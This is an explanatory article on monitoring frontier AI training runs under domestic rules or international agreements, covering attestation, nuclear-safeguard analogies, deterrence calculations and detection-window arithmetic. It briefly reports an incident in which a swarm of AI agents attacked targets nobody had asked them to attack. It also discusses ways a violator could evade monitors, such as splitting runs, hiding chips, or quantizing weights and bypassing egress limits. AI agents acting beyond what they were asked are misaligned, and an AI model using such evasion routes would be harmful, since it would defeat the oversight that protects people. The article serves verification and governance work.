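# Monitoring AI training runs as they happen, to detect prohibited training before the model is copied

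## What a prohibited training run is, and how it could be observed

Monitoring AI training runs as they happen means gathering evidence about what a large group of AI chips is computing before the computation ends. A training run is the whole computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes one. Governments, companies and researchers have discussed rules that would limit such runs or require developers to announce them, mostly because they expect the most capable models to bring risks that cross borders, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, or AI systems that people can no longer control. Any such rule needs a way to check compliance, either during a run or afterwards from records. The timing matters because a trained model is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

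### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start as random values. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text in short pieces called tokens. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program compares this prediction with the token that follows, calculates the small change to each weight that would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. Thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange results, so a large pretraining run occupies a whole cluster for weeks or months.

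The amount of arithmetic is fairly predictable. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a common rule of thumb puts the total for pretraining at

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight and token to make the guess, and four more to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many current models use only some of their weights on each token, and only those weights count. A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP, set by a rule, above which a developer must declare a run, accept monitoring of it, or not carry it out.

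Pretraining produces a model that is good at continuing text and not much else. Developers then train it on examples of the behaviour they want, and after that they use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A grader, often an automatic test, scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For much of this stage the chips are generating attempts, which is the same operation as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model for its users. A cluster doing reinforcement learning can therefore be much harder to recognise as training from outside than one doing pretraining. Training after pretraining can also start from any existing weights, including somebody else's, so a run that adds a dangerous ability can be smaller than the run that made the model.

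Chips fail during long training runs, so developers periodically save checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights, usually with some extra data for restarting. A checkpoint from late in a run is often already a usable model, so there is no single moment when the model comes into existence. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a workshop on verification that May, so someone could carry them away on a portable drive.

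The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for monitoring computing power because chips are physical objects that can be counted and that use a lot of electricity, whereas people can easily copy and share data and algorithms. Chips also come from very few places, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. By the Board's figures, the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. This growth makes the biggest runs harder to hide, but it also gives developers more reason to hide them.

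### Prover, verifier and the evidence that passes between them

The prover is the party that operates the chips and must show that it complies, and the verifier is the party that checks. Under a national law, the prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator. Under a treaty between rivals, each state would be both. The prover does not want to hand over its weights, data or code, since a rival would steal them, but the verifier does not want to take the prover's word. Most of the technical work in this field is an attempt to let the verifier confirm a few narrow facts without learning anything else.

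Attestation is hard-to-forge evidence of what a computer ran. In-training attestation is attestation that the prover produces and the verifier checks while the training run is still going.

A commitment fixes a record without revealing it. The prover runs the record through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and gives the string to the verifier. If the prover later reveals the record, the verifier hashes it and compares the two strings, which will differ if even one character has changed. This keeps the prover from rewriting the record undetected but doesn't establish that the record was true when committed, so the verifier also needs another way to check that.

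A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that runs code in protected memory, which in principle even the machine's owner can't access. The chip takes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls or built in, so that a remote verifier can confirm what is running. The verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* also warns that present versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem when the suspected violator owns the building and so has physical access to the chip.

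A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a statement about hidden data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. A prover might use one to show that a run stayed below some number of FLOP without revealing the run itself. The obstacle has been that producing a proof took many orders of magnitude longer than the computation it was about, though the gap has narrowed over the past two years, mainly for inference. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development.

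A verifier could use more than cryptography. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists six largely independent sources of evidence. One is the security features inside the chips. Two are devices outside the chips: network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which record things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of these could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. They make this claim only for large operations that run thousands of high-end chips for several months.

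### What an agreement might forbid

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China as a reference case in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article in the magazine War on the Rocks. Each state declares in advance any training run that will use more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold is prohibited unless the state has declared it and the other side can monitor it.

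National law in both countries would bind laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters, and require them to keep records that show any tampering. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley argues that detecting a run after the model has been copied gives "information, not a warning", and so also wants attestation during training.

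The agreement lets either side train a model as large as it likes, provided the other knows. This protects both from surprise, though Daley concedes that they may not both want that protection. If a small lead in AI is temporary anyway, each side gives up little by warning the other, and both avoid an emergency scramble. But if a lead could turn into lasting dominance, the country in front has little reason to sign. The article assumes that a small lead is temporary and does not try to prove it. It also leaves out every other country that hosts chips, which a real agreement could not do.

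"Prohibited training run" can mean different things, and what a verifier has to find out depends on the definition. Daley's agreement prohibits training runs above a size threshold unless they are declared and the other side can monitor them, but it sets no upper limit on size. To enforce a rule against undeclared runs, the verifier must establish that no large block of computing power is being used for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues divide this into accounting for all the activity in known data centres and making sure that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could do the same job.

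A rule on size forbids runs above a certain number of FLOP, even when the developer is open about them. The verifier has to measure the compute used and know which computations to count together, because a developer could spread one run over several sites or firms, or break it into stages and call each a separate run. A complete pause on training sets the limit at zero, which simplifies measurement because any training is a breach. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) describes growing interest among specialists in starting with a pause, verified by checking that chips are only running permitted models. Lui cautions against putting most of the technical and political effort into this approach. Checking that training stays within limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, and some governments might accept limits but refuse a pause.

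Other rules cover content or method. They might forbid training on certain data, for instance, or handing the design of the next model over to the current one. They can also set requirements, and *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives the example of requiring training to follow agreed code and data. A FLOP count cannot show whether a run complies with such rules. The verifier needs to know which model, data and code went into the run, and the prover guards these most closely. Restricting only the size of runs may not avoid this problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that checking totals alone, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be sufficient.

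### Where things stood in late 2026

Some calls for verifiable limits on AI development have come from the companies that would be subject to them. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access at every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then attempting to coordinate with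 authoritarian governments in a way that takes "seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with an outline for legislation. It includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These limits restrict method more than size. Amodei still regards a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. Verification under the plan would initially be done by people whom a company has let in, which would be a lot to ask of rival states. Anthropic has acknowledged the difficulty in a passage quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The company writes that a real pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had done so.

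At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Monitoring training runs would fit that description, but so would many other measures.

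The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed, and describes the agreement that technology executives signed with President Trump in September as mainly self-regulation. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) records meetings between the US and Chinese presidents in May and September, and Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But when officials were preparing for talks on AI that summer, an analyst in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected them to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what a frontier model is. Two governments still working on definitions are a long way from a monitored threshold. As of December 2026, no monitoring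 of training runs appears to be in force between any two states.

Only a small group of engineers is building the tools, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME magazine report from August. Amodo is preparing a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, with network taps and recomputation, which means rerunning part of a declared computation to check whether it gives the recorded result. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the electric current flowing into a chip to detect training that its operator had disguised. The May workshop, which FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, who gave much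 of their attention to proving which model a computer is running. Evidence about training matters most for catching a prohibited run in progress, but it came up as a direction for future research and is among the less developed parts of the field.

Experts disagree on how long the rest would take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for verification built into chips and good enough for use between states, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya grants that states currently lean towards acceleration and that better tools alone will probably not change their minds, but argues for doing the research now because leaders who came to want an agreement might have little time to get one. The methods available today are crude. In *Recent work on AI workload verification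 & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to be switched on again.

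## Why detection after copying comes too late to prevent anything

Inspectors who discover a prohibited training run in its third week can demand that it stop. Inspectors who reconstruct the same run from records a year later may establish exactly the same facts, but in Daley's words they have "information, not a warning". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A warning is news that arrives while the recipient can still change the outcome.
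2. Nearly all the value of a training run is in the weights it produces, and whoever has the weights can run the model.
3. Weights are cheap to copy and easy to hide, and no state can prove that it has destroyed every copy.
4. So news that arrives after someone has copied the weights comes too late to change the outcome.

Once a usable copy of the model exists somewhere the verifier can't reach, detection comes too late to keep the violator from having it. There may still be time to affect what the violator does with it.

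The claim about weights is mostly right, since a finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train. But running thousands of AI agents at once still takes a data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by researchers at Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that states could control inference chips tightly enough that only verified models run at large scale. Such controls would make a secretly trained model less valuable, but they would do much less to prevent uses that need only a few machines, such as help with designing a weapon.

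The argument depends mostly on the claim that no state can prove it has deleted every copy of a model. If a state could prove this, the ease of copying would matter less, because a violator caught late could wipe the model under supervision and return both sides roughly to where they started. Harack and colleagues describe the same difficulty with government information systems. A state can open one system to inspection, but the inspectors have no guarantee that it isn't keeping a secret parallel one. Nor can they be sure that it isn't keeping a copy of the model on a drive in a safe. Even if a state really had deleted every copy, its rivals would have to plan as if one remained.

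Control therefore has to come before the model is copied. Harack and colleagues separate four moments in a verification scheme: the prover applies a rule, the prover commits to a record of what it did, the verifier checks the record, and enforcement follows if the check fails. Verifiers generally want short gaps between these moments, while provers may prefer long ones so that they can keep sensitive records locked away for a while before anyone examines them. A delay of some months might be acceptable for the sake of secrecy if the rule covers how a company serves its customers, but if the rule covers training, the violator can copy the model during the delay.

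### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have worked to explicit deadlines for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system called safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material from declared peaceful uses to weapons. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines two of the quantities behind the deadlines.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The figure allows for processing losses, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

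Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA estimates it pessimistically, assuming that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

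According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, detection time should roughly match the estimated conversion time where the agency has not concluded that a state is free of undeclared nuclear material and activities. The IAEA uses this detection time to set timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
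| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a state removes spent reactor fuel containing 8 kilograms of plutonium on 1 March, just after an inspection. The fuel is intensely radioactive, and the state must dissolve it, separate the plutonium chemically and make it into metal components. The IAEA estimates that this takes one to three months, so the components could be ready at any time between early April and early June. Inspectors with a three-month detection goal should discover the loss by about 1 June, which is just in time if the state takes the full three months but two months late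 if it takes only one.

For plutonium metal, the time allowed for detection is three or four times the conversion time, so inspectors could meet the nuclear standard and still detect a theft after the material is ready. This delay is partly offset because few states would have every plant built and every process rehearsed, and a set of metal components is not yet a deliverable weapon. The goals also assume a sudden theft. A state could instead take a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Inspectors look for that by checking whether the quantities entering and leaving a plant add up over a longer period.

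### What corresponds to conversion time for a model

For a training run, the nearest counterpart is the detection window, the time between the first observable sign of a breach and the existence of a usable copy of the model outside the verifier's reach. As with nuclear material, its length depends on what the violator starts with. A state with chips and data but no model has to complete all of pretraining. A state that already has a strong base model needs only the further training that adds the forbidden ability. If an agreement has placed a finished model under seal, the state only has to break the seal and copy the file. These cases run from slowest to fastest, much like low-enriched uranium, spent fuel and plutonium metal. An agreement could set a different deadline for each, but the verifier would then have to know which weights the prover already holds, and the prover has good reason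 to withhold that information.

A compute threshold is the equivalent of a significant quantity if its drafters set it at the amount of training above which they can't rule out a dangerous model. The equivalent of protracted diversion is a long series of small training runs, each below the threshold and each starting from the weights the last one produced.

These counterparts are much less stable than the originals. The 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary give the same significant quantities and conversion times, but no table for AI could last that long. As Daley points out, better algorithms can let a run that complies with the threshold produce a model the threshold was meant to prevent, and letting a model reason for longer when it answers can add abilities without any new training run. Negotiators would have to keep revising both the size of run that counts and the time allowed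 for finding it.

A late checkpoint also leaves less time to intervene than nuclear components do, because it is often usable as it is, while the components still need assembly and a means of delivery.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

People who write about AI verification often borrow from two nuclear traditions without separating them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), a newsletter post written with James McKeon, distinguishes the two. Under safeguards, an international agency checks within a state that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and its central task is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time. In arms control verification, the states that are parties to an agreement check whether each other's behaviour is consistent with what they promised. Their methods vary by treaty. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles,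 had very intrusive inspections, whereas the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works remotely.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit training runs would be arms control, but the idea of a deadline based on conversion time comes from safeguards, where the IAEA applies its goals to states that have accepted outside inspection. Two rivals would instead have to negotiate their own deadline, and each would be deciding how quickly the other could catch it cheating. Panda and McKeon add that although the technology for nuclear verification has limits, the main obstacles have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

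Baker, who later led the RAND paper on six layers of verification, compares nuclear and AI verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Both involve equipment with legitimate as well as forbidden uses, and both require access to places full of secrets. In both, inspectors can do much of their work by counting scarce physical items, whether uranium or chips. AI is easier to verify in one respect, because the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium. But centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to verify compliance by examining software or computer chips.

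The record of nuclear inspections is fairly good. Baker looked at the strongest widely used system for each of three kinds of treaty (non-proliferation, limits on US and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans) and found no known major failure in any of them. Weaker, older systems did fail. Early IAEA safeguards concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. But every programme that inspectors missed was discovered or abandoned before the state had a weapon. A bomb programme takes years and many steps, which gave intelligence agencies and others time to notice what inspectors had overlooked, whereas a training run leaves far less time.

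When the IAEA gets an ambiguous result, it often responds by establishing the facility's physical inventory again, as Baker and colleagues describe. This is slow and expensive, but it works because the amount of plutonium is limited and it has to be somewhere. Inspectors could recount chips in the same way. But recounting weights would not reveal a copy, because copying leaves the original file in place. The analogy with nuclear material is therefore reasonably good for the computation but poor for the weights it produces, which is a strong reason to concentrate on detecting the computation.

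### Whether late detection can still deter

Late detection can prevent some violations if the prospect of it deters cheating. Tax inspectors often find fraud years after it happens, and the risk of being caught then is one reason people file honest returns.

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell study a similar kind of cheat, a party who is willing to break the rules of a joint computation but wants to avoid exposure. They think this describes many companies and governments. Their protocols guarantee that the honest side notices an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives a deterrence factor of one half. With ten copies, it rises to nine tenths. A cheat who escapes detection can still learn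 the other party's secrets. A verifier who opened randomly chosen records from a finished training run would also have only some probability of detecting a violation.

Whether the odds are good enough depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be the gain from a prohibited model, *C* the cost that follows exposure, and *p* the probability of detection. If detection comes after copying, the violator keeps the model either way, so the expected result of cheating is

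*G* − *p* × *C*.

Cheating doesn't pay if *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. If detection comes early enough to stop the run, the violator gets the model only when nobody notices, and the expected result is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *C*.

Suppose that exposure costs the violator 50 units of whatever it values, and take a 90 per cent chance of detection, which the 2001 glossary gives as the "high" level for nuclear material accounting. The expected result of cheating is then:

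| Gain from the model | Detection after copying | Detection in time to stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −15 | −42 |
| 200 | +155 | −25 |
| 1,000 | +955 | +55 |

With a modest gain of 30, timing hardly matters, because cheating is a bad bet whether detection comes in time or too late. At the IAEA's "low" detection probability, 20 per cent, it would be a good bet either way. With a gain of 200, late detection cannot deter cheating at any probability, because a violator who was certain to be caught would still end up 150 units ahead. Timely detection would deter it if the probability were above 80 per cent. With a gain of 1,000, even a monitor that can stop the run needs a detection probability above 95 per cent to deter cheating.

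These calculations treat the violator's loss from exposure, *C*, as fixed, which makes late detection look more effective than it is. A state whose new model gave it a decisive military or economic advantage could more easily withstand sanctions or threaten the states that imposed them, so *C* would shrink as *G* grew. If the other side stopped the run first, the violator would not have that advantage.

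Monitoring can also reduce what a developer gains from evasion, even if it catches no one. A 1989 report, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, uses a framework in which inspections affect both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the evader. A developer hiding from inspectors might have to use fewer chips, spread them out and accept a slower run and a weaker model.

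No one can measure these quantities for a real government. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though it expects better detection capabilities to deter more, and it attributes the effect to the risk of *early* detection. In practice, states bargain over how much detection is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a technical finding by seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

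Late detection can also lead states that would rather comply to cheat. Baker observes that weak verification gives each party more reason to cheat before the other does. A government that expects to learn of a rival's breach only after the model exists may decide to break the agreement first.

### What happens after detection

Exposure hurts a violator only if somebody imposes consequences. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem when governments were arguing mostly about how to detect secret nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a violator only if it expected the consequences to outweigh the gains. In a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he wrote that a state will cheat even when detection is very likely if it thinks it can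 "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

Iklé did not expect much from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them for long-term policies that seemed more promising than punishing a past violation. He divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures would put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. He doubted that these would deter anyone, because the cheat's view would be "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures would go further, with higher military spending and a willingness to compete harder than before. They would deter better, but the injured country would have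 to be visibly ready to bear the burden.

Forty years later, Roberts found the situation less bleak in some ways. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling violations, and the American negotiator with North Korea credited sanctions with helping bring its leaders to a decision. But states showed little interest in punishing breaches that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries did little about North Korea, for instance, and East Asian countries did little about Iraq.

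With AI, the obvious restorative measure is for the injured state to resume training and try to make up the lost ground. If it succeeds, late detection will have prevented the violator from gaining a lasting lead, though not from building the model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time there might be for this. In its example, two countries have paused development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. The time left to respond is this catch-up period minus any delay in putting the response into effect, whether or not anyone has copied the model.

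The follower's catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later can move faster. After two years, the follower in Gan's example would need only 5.74 months to draw level. A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. Once it falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile for both countries until 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. They depend on Gan's assumptions that compute doubles every six months and about what each outcome is worth to each country.

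In Gan's model, both countries gain from a mutual pause, mainly because it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. A violator who provokes a restart therefore loses something it valued, which is a worse outcome for it than the "tails we're even" that Iklé described. But the injured state gives up the same benefit by restarting, which makes its threat to restart less convincing. If the agreement was meant to keep anyone from building an AI system that people can't control, the injured state would be answering one dangerous programme by starting a second. Gan's governments restart because he assumes that recovering their position is worth the added risk. A real government might decide that it isn't, and a rival might count on that.

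Detection after copying can still help limit the damage. A government that learns of a model with strong hacking abilities can repair its most exposed systems, and if the model has dangerous knowledge of biology, it can tighten controls on laboratory supplies. A failure can also lead to better monitoring. After undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in the early 1990s, the IAEA began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a template for agreements that give inspectors wider access. Such measures can reduce the harm from the current violation or help with the next one, but they offer much weaker protection if a single use of the model could do irreversible harm or if the training itself is dangerous.

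### Who would agree to give warning

Timely detection requires a state to accept monitors in its data centres before it has done anything wrong. Daley concedes that a state expecting its lead to last has little reason to accept them, because a warning would give its rival a chance to react before the lead became permanent.

This result is awkward because it involves the same large gains that make deterrence fail in the table above. When the stakes are modest, late detection and a credible penalty may be enough. When the stakes are very high, only detection during the run has much chance of working, but the state most likely to win then has the most to lose by allowing it. The case for monitoring during training is strongest between these extremes, when a secret model would be worth more than any likely punishment but would not permanently decide the competition. The case may also hold when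 the stakes are very high but neither government knows who would win.

That uncertainty may not last. Daley notes that advances in AI can change governments' expectations of how decisive the race will be, and so whether disclosure reassures or alarms them. A government might accept monitors while it thinks the race is open, then see results from its own laboratories that persuade it the race is no longer open.

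## How long the detection window is

The length of the detection window depends mostly on how long training and copying take, and simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of both.

### How long training takes

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number that the chips complete each second:

run length = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

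Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that goes into training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for one another, or for a restart after a failure. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together complete 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days. With ten times as many chips at the same utilisation, it would take about 29 days.

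These numbers are realistic for 2026. The chip in the example is roughly an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November, puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's mid-2026 list was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the year's largest models.

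Some very capable models needed much less. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published details of the company's training in December. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from these details that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that, because of the word "mostly", the company's largest models could have used more.

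With the example's chips and utilisation, the formula gives these run lengths:

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 1.9 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days | 9.6 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 19 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half, since an H100 then reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a note on Epoch AI's methods. On the other hand, the table assumes that a single run gets every chip and speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. In practice, communication between chips eventually limits the speedup, and owners have other uses for their hardware. For example, *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI's August profile of the site, lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as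 users.

By outside estimates, the largest real runs usually take three to four months (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). A 10²⁷ FLOP run of that length would need about 270,000 of the example's chips. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. However, developers have little reason to train for longer than about nine months. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must choose its chips and algorithms when the run starts. Starting earlier gives more training time but locks in older technology. If the technology improves at a continuous rate *g* per year, the value of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and the same money buys 1.35 times as much chip performance. This makes *g* about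 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months.

A developer trying to avoid detection has a different trade-off, between time and the number of chips it must divert or hide. To finish 10²⁶ FLOP within 8.6 months, it would need about 11,000 of the example's chips. A verifier would have those 8.6 months to find a secret site of that size, but might see no sign of it. If a state instead took over a declared data centre with a million chips, the same run would last three days, but the verifier would already be watching the building and would probably notice that the usual customers had disappeared.

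The secret site and most commercial training fit the large, months-long operations that Baker and colleagues consider. A three-day run on a million chips is easily large enough to fit, but much too short.

### How long copying takes

Network speeds are in bits per second and there are eight bits in a byte, so

copying time = size of the weights in bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, reported model sizes have stayed near one trillion weights for three years, but the frontier laboratories no longer report theirs. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, suggests that a model making full use of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have at least 5 to 10 trillion weights.

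| Number of weights | Size at 16 bits | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 gigabytes | 51 seconds | 14 hours |
| 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| 5 trillion | 10 terabytes | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

Over a fast connection, copying adds almost nothing to the detection window. Over the slow connection, copying a two-terabyte model takes 18.5 days, which would extend the window for a 29-day run by more than half. The violator can shorten the transfer by rounding each weight to fewer bits. At four bits, the same model would take less than five days to send and would usually perform only a little worse.

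### Limits on outgoing data

Data centres normally have fast connections, so somebody would have to impose a limit on outgoing bandwidth, also called an egress limit. This means sending all traffic that leaves a protected part of the network through a few controlled points and capping the rate there. It works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a group of 72 chips serving a large model needs to send and receive about 1.4 megabytes per second (roughly 11 megabits). A thief who took over that entire allowance would still need about 16 days to copy two terabytes.

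The protection weakens as the site grows. A data centre with a thousand such groups might legitimately need a thousand times the bandwidth, which would be enough to copy the weights out in under 25 minutes. A tight limit is therefore much more practical for a cluster that only trains models than for one that serves millions of customers. A large serving site could apply a separate limit to each group of chips, but then the verifier would have to make sure nobody was sending different parts of the model through different groups. Companies also have good reasons to move weights between their own data centres, and any exception to the limit could also be used to copy the weights elsewhere.

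Sarbakysh and Moskvin name Anthropic as one company that has adopted outgoing limits, as part of its ASL-3 security measures. Their own experiments concern a separate limit on traffic between chips, meant to hinder training. Outgoing limits were originally a defence against theft, and a company protecting its own model wants them to work. Under an agreement between rival states, however, the suspected violator owns the network and could remove the limit, add another cable or carry the weights out on a drive. The verifier would need to seal the controlled points or watch them continuously, and would also need a way to control physical storage.

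Even a perfect limit would leave the weights on the violator's chips. A violator that can expel the inspectors and keep running the model there doesn't need to copy it first. The limit is most useful when the verifier, or someone cooperating with it, could still cut the power or secure the building in the extra time the limit provides.

### What has to happen within the window

For monitoring to give warning,

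measuring + evaluating + challenging + deciding + halting < time left before a usable copy exists.

Measuring includes waiting for the next batch of data. Analysts then judge whether the data look like prohibited training. If they do, the verifier challenges the operator to explain them or allow an inspection. Someone then has to decide that the explanation is inadequate, and the chips have to stop running.

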